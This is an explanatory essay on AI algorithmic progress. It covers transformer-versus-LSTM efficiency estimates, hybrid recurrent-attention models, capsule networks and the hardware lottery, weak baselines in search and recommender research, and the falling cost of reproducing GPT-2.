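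Because a method's value can depend on how much compute is used, a freeze on compute would slow progress more than the old estimates implied. However, a method that looks mediocre now could become valuable once chips are cheaper, so a stall would not necessarily leave researchers short of ideas to try.

Finding such methods may take a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest post, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of it to develop and validate. The transformer is a partial exception. It beat the recurrent systems while using less compute, and its advantage is visible even in models that train in hours. However, small experiments in 2017 could not have shown how large that advantage would become.

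### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest point of the 3,360 estimate is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and the LSTM curve has to be extended by about five powers of ten to reach 2023 scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even though they kept the curves matched to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930, about twice the later figure.

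The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, all the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to do relatively better on longer text. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining.

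The estimated share of the gain from the two scale-dependent changes is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in log terms when the difference in exponents changed by 25%. The finding that improvements overlap does not depend on a long extrapolation.

### Does the bias affect current forecasts?

These results are now part of a debate about whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which some researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In many models, the answer depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If past efficiency gains relied on rising compute, the past growth rate of efficiency is too high to use when compute stays constant.

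Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the argument but thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows little between measurements. In his invented example, where the gap is a year, a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to train a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with its 2025 methods, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

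The curves for LSTMs and transformers support Davidson here. Their exponents imply that tripling the transformer's compute raises its gain over the LSTM by a factor of only about 1.5, and few other changes are likely to depend as much on scale. The large distortions come from comparing today's models with a baseline that used many powers of ten less compute. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

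### Recurrence comes back

The transformer's main weakness is that long texts take a lot of memory and computation. It has to store a key and a value for every earlier token and go through all of them to produce the next one. A recurrent network needs only its fixed-size memory, and since about 2020 researchers have developed versions that also train quickly.

One route is to leave the softmax out of attention. The output for a query q is then the sum of every earlier value v multiplied by the match between its key k and q. The network can add up the products of values and keys as it goes along, in a single table S:

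S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, output = S_t q_t

The table stays the same size however long the text is. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) formally proves that this "linear attention" is a kind of recurrent network. A popular variant, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies the old table by a decay factor, which acts like the LSTM's forget gate. It also erases what it had stored under a similar key before writing the new value. Its gates depend only on the current token, not on the previous output as an LSTM's do, so a chip can process many steps together.

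A fixed-size table can't hold everything, so such networks are poor at recalling details from earlier in a text. Developers therefore mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 include Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, Kimi Linear from Moonshot AI, and Nemotron-H from Nvidia.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison at a realistic size in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept nearly everything else the same. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% less training compute and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% less. Those are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, compared with 128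 megabytes for a common form of full attention. The hybrid was slightly worse on a few tests, including one of programming.

The best ratio of recurrent to attention layers is still uncertain. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models and recommends three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer, because recall gets worse with fewer attention layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) uses seven to one in its larger model. Hybrids also still have weaknesses, and those in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) could not reliably answer questions that required combining two facts.

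Developers can build a hybrid from a finished transformer instead of training one from scratch. As *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes, they can keep some of the transformer's attention layers and convert the rest to recurrent ones by distillation. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) addresses the difficulty of choosing which layers to keep. Much of what a transformer has learned can carry over to a hybrid, along with the methods, data and chips, whereas the change of design in 2017 made the trained weights of LSTMs useless.

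## Geoffrey Hinton's 2017 call to start again, and capsule networks

The transformer kept backpropagation, as every successful neural network design had since the 1980s. In September 2017, three months after the transformer paper came out, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation popular, told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Axios also reported him as saying that a big advance would probably need entirely new methods. Other scientists at the same conference in Toronto disagreed.

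Hinton later said that Axios had left out the context. In an interview for Ford (2018), *Architects of Intelligence*, he explained that he had been talking about how the brain works. He said there were reasons to think that the brain does not use backpropagation, and if so, whatever it does use would be worth trying in artificial systems. He added that giving up backpropagation "would be crazy".

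This explanation fits what he was working on, though it doesn't fit the words "throw it all away" very well. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), published two weeks after the Axios report, he complained that most conferences consisted of minor variations on existing methods. He wanted some researchers to look for what the methods did badly. Even taken literally, his remark was about one procedure for training neural networks. Hinton still expected AI to run on neural networks, so the data and chips used for them would have remained useful.

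### How a capsule network works

In October 2017 Hinton's group at Google tried a new approach of its own. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) aimed to fix the trouble convolutional networks have recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. To cope, these networks need either more feature detectors or more labelled pictures, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary.

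A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a list of numbers, or vector. The length of the vector stands for the probability that something is in the picture, such as a loop or a digit, and its direction stands for properties such as position, width and slant. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the network shrinks each capsule's total input s with a "squashing" function:

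v = ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) × s / ‖s‖

Here ‖s‖ is the length of s. The first factor sets the new length, and the second keeps the direction. An input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01, an input of length 1 with 0.5, and an input of length 10 with 0.99.

The network then has to decide which parts belong to which whole. It does this by "routing by agreement", which works as follows for each lower capsule i and higher capsule j:

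1. Multiply the lower capsule's output u_i by a learned matrix W_ij. The result, û_ij, is a prediction of what the higher capsule's output should be, judging by this part alone.
2. Give each connection a score b_ij, starting at 0, and turn the scores into weights with a softmax: c_ij = e^(b_ij) / Σ_k e^(b_ik). The weights from each lower capsule add up to 1.
3. Add up the weighted predictions for each higher capsule, s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij, and squash the sum to get v_j.
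4. Add the match between prediction and output, û_ij · v_j, to the score b_ij, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a picture contains a loop and a stroke, which might form a 9 or a 6. Both parts give the prediction (2, 0) for the 9. For the 6, the loop gives (2, 0) and the stroke gives (−2, 0). These differ because no single 6 could have its loop and stroke in those places. All the weights start at 0.5, so the sum for the 9 is (2, 0), which squashes to a length of 0.8, and the sum for the 6 is zero. The match for the 9 is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which raises its weights to 0.83 in the second round. They reach 0.97 in the third, when the 9 has a length of 0.94 and the 6 is still at zero.

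Sabour and colleagues used three rounds of routing. Their network had 1,152 lower capsules, with 8 numbers each. It had ten higher capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each.

Routing recomputes the weights c for every picture, but the matrices W have to be learned, and the group trained them using backpropagation with the Adam optimizer. *Matrix capsules with EM routing*, a follow-up from the same group, describes backpropagating through the routing rounds as well. The first layer was an ordinary convolution with rectified units, and the software was Google's TensorFlow. Capsules were an alternative to the convolutional design, but they still depended on backpropagation, which Hinton had talked about throwing away.

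### Early results

Sabour and colleagues compared their network with convolutional networks on three kinds of handwritten digits:

| Test | Capsule network's error | Convolutional network's error |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits (MNIST) | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits on top of each other | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Digits rotated, sheared or resized | 21% | 34% |

On MNIST the difference was 14 pictures out of 10,000, though the capsule network had fewer than a quarter as many weights. Routing alone did not produce this gain, since three rounds beat one only when the network also had to redraw each digit from its capsule's output. The result on overlapping digits was more impressive. Three rounds of routing instead of one cut the error there from 7.5% to 5.2%.

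Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were much weaker. Seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on the collection. Sabour and colleagues thought the varied backgrounds were the reason, since capsules work best when they can account for everything in a picture. They wrote that capsules probably needed "a lot more small insights" to beat a highly developed technology.

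Hinton was confident that the insights would come. He told MIT Technology Review that the theory had to be right and that "the fact that it doesn't work is just a temporary annoyance". He had some reason to be patient, because he had waited 26 years for a network trained with backpropagation to win an image contest.

### Why capsules did not spread

Barham and Isard, who worked on capsules at Google, blamed the tools. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argued that engineers were making standard benchmarks run faster while gradually making it harder to try new ideas. Neural network programs rely on kernels, routines that engineers have tuned by hand for a particular chip. Excellent kernels exist for convolution and for multiplying large matrices, but a capsule layer uses many small matrices (11,520 in the digit network), and nobody had written a good kernel for that.

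Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips, which almost all researchers were using. Some compilers could generate new kernels automatically, but only for small pieces of code, and these kernels were often slow. In a test on an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic searching produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. The best solution for capsules was to rearrange the data so that standard kernels could handle it, which meant copying about 100 times more data than necessary.

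A simpler explanation is that capsules did not work well on harder pictures. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five routing methods on CIFAR-10. They compared each one with the same network without routing, in which every connection had equal weight. With the original method, the network scored 88.4% after three rounds of routing and 90.9% without routing. Only one of the five methods improved the score, by 0.15 percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

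Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, examined 121 versions of the network and found part of the reason. Early in training, many capsules stopped responding to any picture, and they never recovered. In one network 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead, and in other experiments the share reached 84%. A capsule dies when its output and its outgoing weights both get close to zero. The slope for each is proportional to the other, so backpropagation can no longer change either. Deeper networks had more dead capsules, which is a serious problem for a method that was supposed to build objects from parts over many layers.

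The early successes have not held up well either. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested the components of capsule networks separately and found that routing could make a network less robust to distorted digits. In tests that included overlapping digits, a simple convolutional network with some of the other components was more robust than the capsule network.

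The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find had an accuracy of 60.07% on ImageNet, against about 90% for the best networks of other kinds. The comparison is partly unfair, because those networks were far larger and were trained on far more images. But a ResNet-50 had reached 75.3% in 2015, before capsule networks with routing existed.

Slow kernels can't explain most of this. Paik and colleagues trained the networks with and without routing on the same pictures for the same number of passes, and the ones without it were usually more accurate. Better tools might have helped researchers find a routing method that worked by letting them try more ideas in the same time. However, the 2017 paper led to a lot of follow-up work, including many new routing methods, despite the poor tools. Weak results were probably the main reason capsules didn't spread, and the tools a secondary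 one.

Attention weights vectors in much the same way as routing. In routing, the weights *leaving* each lower capsule add up to 1, so the higher capsules compete and some can end up with almost nothing. In attention, the weights *arriving* at each position add up to 1, so every position receives something. By the formulas Mitterreiter and colleagues give, routing also takes roughly 16 times as many operations as attention for a layer of 1,000 vectors with 16 numbers each, whatever chip the layer runs on.

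### The hardware lottery

Even if capsules are a poor example, Barham and Isard's argument raises a problem for the view that AI research builds on itself. The field's accumulated chips, software and skills suit the current method. They help new methods that resemble it but may handicap those that don't, so a field could get stuck with a method partly because it has built so much around it.

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is the neural network. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and in the 1980s and 1990s several attempts to build special chips for neural networks failed because too few people would buy them. Video-game graphics cards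 later turned out to be suitable for this work. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, which are good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse as companies design more chips for neural networks. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Developers therefore build chips for methods that already make money. Hooker doesn't claim that capsules would have succeeded on different chips, and she admits that it is hard to test how an idea would have done on other hardware.

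Funders and reviewers can favour the current method too. Hinton told Ford that referees had rejected Yann LeCun's computer vision papers because they thought neural networks were the wrong approach, even though his systems beat the best existing ones. By 2018 the preference had reversed. Hinton said that governments and companies used "AI" to mean deep learning, and he thought a university that asked for a share of AI funding by citing its older kind of AI research was exploiting confusion about the term.

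But these advantages have not been enough to keep a method in place. Symbolic AI once had its own programming languages and computers and most of the funding, and researchers still left it. Computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks within about two years of AlexNet. Lock-in seems to delay a better method until somebody can demonstrate it clearly, and the delay can be long if doing so requires hardware that nobody is making.

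General tools can shorten that delay by making unusual ideas easier to try. Hooker recommends programming languages that let researchers describe a calculation without worrying about the chip, and software that tunes the program automatically. Such tools have improved since Barham and Isard's experiments. *Task-Based Tensor Computations on Modern GPUs* (2025) describes Cypress, a system that manages the movement of data around the chip. Its programs multiplied matrices at 0.88 to 1.06 times the speed of Nvidia's hand-tuned library, and calculated attention at 0.80 to 0.98 times the speed of the best existing program. Dao (2025) adds in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs* that kernels are easier for language models to write in these higher-level languages.

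But these are standard operations, and good results on them don't guarantee good results on something as unusual as capsule routing. People also disagree about whether PyTorch and JAX, two leading software frameworks for neural networks, would be much use for a method without backpropagation. Researchers often change their methods to suit the chips. Recurrent networks came back partly because their designers removed the dependence on previous outputs that had kept chips idle.

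### What Hinton proposed later

In 2022 Hinton did publish a way of training networks without backpropagation. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a later study of how such networks behave during training, explains that the method replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes. One uses positive data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and the other uses negative data, such as the same picture with the label "3". Each layer has its own measure of "goodness", which in Hinton's main version is the sum of its squared outputs. Training raises the goodness for positive data and lowers it for negative data.

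If a layer has two units with outputs of 2 and 1 for the correct label, its goodness is 5. If the wrong label gives 1.5 and 1, the goodness is 3.25. Subtracting a threshold of 4 and applying a sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.32 that the data is positive, and training pushes them towards 1 and 0. Each layer needs only the slopes for its own weights, so no error signal has to travel back from later layers. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), the method in effect trains a series of networks with one hidden layer each.

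This comes much closer to what Hinton seemed to call for in 2017, but it too would keep the data, the layers and most of the arithmetic. Hinton found it somewhat slower than backpropagation and slightly less accurate on small problems. He did not expect it to replace backpropagation, except perhaps where saving power matters most.

By then his opinion of backpropagation was rising. One reason he gave for leaving Google in May 2023, at the age of 75, was that he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In interviews that spring he pointed out that large language models knew far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, though in 2017 he had looked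 to the brain for something better than backpropagation. He also thought digital systems could share what they learned more easily, since identical copies can exchange their weights. He had told Ford in 2018 that people can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike.

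## Research areas where reported gains did not add up

Capsule networks did well on overlapping digits in 2017, but their lead disappeared when other researchers tested them more carefully. In some areas of AI research, most published improvements have disappeared in the same way. Papers in these areas reported gains year after year while the best results hardly changed, which is strong evidence against the view that progress in the field builds on itself.

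### A decade of search results

A search engine should list the documents relevant to a query first. Researchers often score this by average precision. At the position of each relevant document, they calculate the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, and then average these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine lists them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The engine's score is the mean average precision over many queries.

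Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected the scores reported for search systems in papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. All the papers used test collections from TREC, an evaluation that the US standards agency runs every year. A collection stays the same after its release, so a 2008 score on it can be compared with a 1998 score. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, but Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that search had improved.

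*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues on the same survey, reports that the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 collections, which made the lack of progress hard to notice. On TREC's 1998 collection, most later results fell between the median and the best of the original systems' results. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 there, and only four results published after its release were better. Scores did keep rising on one 2003 web search task.

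The main cause was weak baselines. A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one with, and it is weak if it performs well below the best method available. Suppose the best system scores 0.30, and a paper describes a technique that raises a baseline from 0.20 to 0.23. The gain may be statistically significant, but search has improved only if the technique also helps the system that scores 0.30.

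Adding one search technique to another may not help, because their gains can overlap. Stemming reduces "dogs" to "dog", so a query for one finds documents containing the other. Query expansion adds words from the top results to the query, and may add "dog" to a search for "dogs". Each technique improves a plain system, but the second finds fewer new documents once the first is in place. Two papers can therefore each report a gain of 0.03 even if combining their techniques gains little more than 0.03.

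Armstrong and colleagues tested common techniques in a single search engine and found that gains added up on average but not always. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) tested techniques for making search results more varied on 71 TREC systems. A technique's significant gain over a weak system was a poor predictor of its effect on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

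Kharazmi and colleagues also corrected the usual reading of the 2009 survey. Its charts compared results for short queries with a record that usually came from longer, more informative queries. Among results for short queries alone, papers had beaten the original record more than once on every collection the team re-examined, and most papers had beaten it on two of the collections. So search had improved somewhat, although weak baselines were common.

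Weak baselines were still common ten years later. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that used TREC's 2004 collection. Only six beat the best system of 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. In 36 papers, the baseline scored below the median system of 2004. Yang and colleagues then added five neural networks, one at a time, to a well-tuned keyword system. Only one produced a significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315. Companies could train such networks on records of what their users clicked, but these tests give little evidence of how well that worked.

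### Neural recommenders and simple rivals

Recommender systems suggest films, articles or products based on people's past choices. A simple nearest-neighbour method recommends items whose audiences overlap with the audiences of items a person already likes. If 100 people watched each of two films and 50 watched both, the similarity between the films is 50 / √(100 × 100), or 0.5.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined whether neural networks had improved on such methods. They found 18 papers from 2015 to 2018, at four leading conferences, that proposed a neural method for recommending a short list of items. They asked the authors for any missing code and data and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven of the papers, because the rest lacked working code or usable data.

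They ran the seven neural methods with the best settings reported in the original papers, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple one. The seventh, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simplest methods but did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

| Neural method and dataset | Measure | Neural method | Alternative |
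|---|---|---|---|
| CMN, Epinions | Right item in the top 5 | 42.0% | 54.3%, the most popular items for everyone |
| NeuMF, Pinterest | Right item in the top 5 | 70.2% | 71.1%, a simple graph method |
| NeuMF, MovieLens | Right item in the top 5 | 54.9% | 55.9%, SLIM |
| SpectralCF, MovieLens | Share of right items in the top 20 | 18.4% | 29.1%, a simple graph method |
| Mult-VAE, Netflix | Share of right items in the top 20 | 26.3% | 25.5%, SLIM |

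The original papers reported better results partly because their authors had put less effort into tuning the baselines. Later papers also reused weak baselines. Several compared their methods with NeuMF, although a well-tuned older method could already beat it.

Two papers reported results from whichever pass through the training data scored best on the test set. A network's score varies from pass to pass, partly by chance, so choosing the best one makes luck look like progress. If ten versions of a network are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of about one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Researchers should choose the version on separate validation data and use the test data only once.

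On the MovieLens test data that came with its code, SpectralCF found 50% more of the right items than the best simple method. But popular films were far more common in that data than they would have been in a random sample. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the paper described, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular films to everyone.

A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods. Many of the public datasets in these studies were small, with a few hundred thousand ratings, so neural networks may do better on the much larger datasets that companies hold.

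Metric learning trains networks to represent similar pictures by similar lists of numbers. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared its methods under equal conditions in 2020 and found that years of reported improvements had been marginal at best. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed in 2017 that a thoroughly tuned standard LSTM could outperform several newer recurrent designs.

### Transformer modifications

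By 2021 researchers had proposed many modifications to the transformer, but most of the models in wide use contained few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google. Their baseline model had 223 million weights. Where they could, they kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation about the same as the baseline's, and they nearly always used the same training settings. They measured each model's loss after pretraining and its performance on four language tasks.

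| Version | Pretraining loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 |
| Switch Transformer, a type of mixture-of-experts | 1.758 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.785 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.821 |
| Evolved Transformer, a design found by automatic search | 1.863 |
| Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly | 2.053 |

Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were usually small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests. Narang and colleagues suspected that many modifications depended on details of the software they were developed in. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied said they were correct.

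The link with the codebase may partly reflect Noam Shazeer's skill at finding improvements. Shazeer, a co-author of the study and of the original transformer paper, had helped develop several of the winners, including SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts transformers. An experiment in one codebase can't separate the effect of that skill from a hidden advantage in the software.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using models of 1.2 billion weights and 19 modifications, nearly all of them newer. The baseline averaged 48.3% on 12 tests. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random numbers to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

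Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that amount. But if researchers test 19 useless changes and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only the gains from HybridNorm and Softpick remained significant. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, had improved the average score by 0.9 points.

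The results for their larger models are more encouraging. Seven promising modifications or combinations finished training at 3 billion weights, and all seven scored 0.9 to 1.7 points above the baseline. They trained the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run might explain part of the difference. Still, several of these changes probably help a little, and a strict statistical test that screens out false gains can also miss real ones this small.

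### Faster optimizers and better reasoners

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models, and papers on rival optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW and tuned the settings of each one separately. They measured speed by how much text a model needed to reach a given loss.

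The best rivals to AdamW were at most 1.4 times as fast on small models, and only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights. Many of the larger claimed speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had copied a training recipe based on GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer no faster than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared up to twice as fast in those comparisons.

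Wen and colleagues also found that rankings could reverse before the end of training, so a comparison halfway through might favour the wrong method. Their curves predicted that Muon, one of the best rivals, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports instead that Muon and similar optimizers keep their advantage if researchers adjust the settings correctly as models grow. Moonshot AI chose a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, though that is not a controlled comparison.

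These researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they thought a useful change should work without special tuning. But Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers need different settings. For example, the best value for weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Fixed settings show whether a change works in an existing training recipe, but not what it can achieve with its own tuning, so the studies of transformer modifications may underestimate how many could be useful. Tuning isn't always enough, however. Narang and colleagues tried 25 more versions of the Universal Transformer, and even the best had a higher loss than the baseline.

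Reasoning models have raised similar concerns, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-examines their reported gains. Small tests are one reason for caution. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for these models, has only 30 questions a year. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a 5-point gain from one run is very little evidence of improvement. But chance can't explain the gold-medal scores that models later reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

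### What survived

A field can make steady progress even if most of its papers add nothing, as long as a few changes survive independent tests and other developers adopt them. Open language models make it possible to check this, because their developers publish the designs. Zhao and colleagues describe RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary positions and grouped-query attention as standard in model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Most open models also normalise before each step instead of after it, and many of the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models.

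| Change to the 2017 transformer | Evidence from later tests |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step | 1.87-fold compute saving on its own (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Rotary positions, which mark word order by rotating queries and keys | 1.44-fold saving on its own (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| RMSNorm | Lower loss and 5% faster training (Narang and colleagues) |
| SwiGLU | Lower loss at the same speed (Narang and colleagues) |
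| Mixture-of-experts | Lower loss for 5% more calculation, but nearly three times as many weights (Narang and colleagues) |
| Grouped-query attention, in which several queries share keys and values | A quarter as many keys and values to store in the models of Zhao and colleagues |

Three of the changes that did well in Narang and colleagues' 2021 tests are common in today's models, which suggests that independent testing can identify lasting improvements. But some others that did well, such as product key memories, never became standard. Adoption is also imperfect evidence that a change helps, because developers copy one another's recipes and may keep a part that does little.

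So the reply holds, but the list is short for about nine years of work. Most of the gains are modest, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they partly overlap. The number of papers reporting improvements is a very poor measure of how fast the field is advancing.

Search research eventually made a large gain by borrowing from another field. Lin (2018) had criticised neural search methods for beating only weak baselines. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer pretrained on general text, and within three months Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho had adapted it to rank search results. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports the results on MS MARCO, a public test based on real queries. A system gets 1 point if the first correct passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The best system scored 0.281 on 2 January 2019,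 and five days later BERT scored 0.359.

Other teams confirmed the result within weeks. Lin withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written a year after the original article. Researchers had shown that a pretrained model could learn to rank well without the huge click records that only companies had. Many systems still use BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, to find candidate documents, which a transformer then ranks.

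## Rebuilding GPT-2 with later data, methods and hardware

The studies of search and recommendation found that published gains are a poor guide to progress. A more literal test of starting over is to redo old work and compare the cost. OpenAI released GPT-2, a transformer with about 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. It is the best case for this test because Andrej Karpathy has rebuilt it several times in public.

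### From $43,000 to $43

OpenAI trained GPT-2 for seven days on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices. Renting them at the time, at $8 an hour each, would have cost about $43,000, according to Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). His program, nanochat, trains a model on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips until it beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests.

| Run | Training time | Cost |
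|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | About 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | About 12 hours | $288 |
| nanochat, 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 |
| nanochat, 3 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| nanochat, 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 |

The cost for 2024 comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the time for October 2025 from Willison's *nanochat*, and the times for 2026 from nanochat's *Leaderboard*. All the nanochat costs are based on a price of $24 an hour for the eight chips. The 2024 model matched GPT-2 on a different test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage.

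These prices cover one successful run, not the failed experiments before it. Because the scores are so close to GPT-2's 0.2565, chance also affects whether a run beats it. When Karpathy repeated the run of 3 March seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Only four beat GPT-2, though the average narrowly did. Still, anyone who lost GPT-2 today could replace it for about a thousandth of the original price.

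### Where the savings came from

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it needs, how many operations a dollar buys at the chips' top speed, and how much of that speed the software actually uses. Published figures allow a rough split of the fall from $43,000 to $73:

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 22-fold |
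| Operations per dollar at top speed | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6.3-fold |
| Share of top speed used | 12% | 50% | 4.2-fold |

The three factors multiply to about 590. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half the saving came from better methods and data, which reduced the number of operations. Cheaper chips account for a little under 30%, and software that uses more of the chips' capacity accounts for the rest.

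The split is less certain than the total, because OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text. Estimates run from 12 to 100. Gundlach assumes ten, close to the most credible estimate, and thinks GPT-2's training compute could be three times higher or lower than this implies. If it was three times higher, methods and data account for a 66-fold saving and software for only a 1.4-fold saving.

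For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to chips, 3 to methods and data, and 2.25 to software. But the speed he uses for the H100 is about twice what the chip can reach in ordinary 16-bit training. Correcting this halves the chip factor and doubles the software factor, which brings both close to the figures in the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* puts the software factor at up to 20, while a reader replying there argues for about 2, because the share of top speed that large training runs achieve has barely changed in six years.

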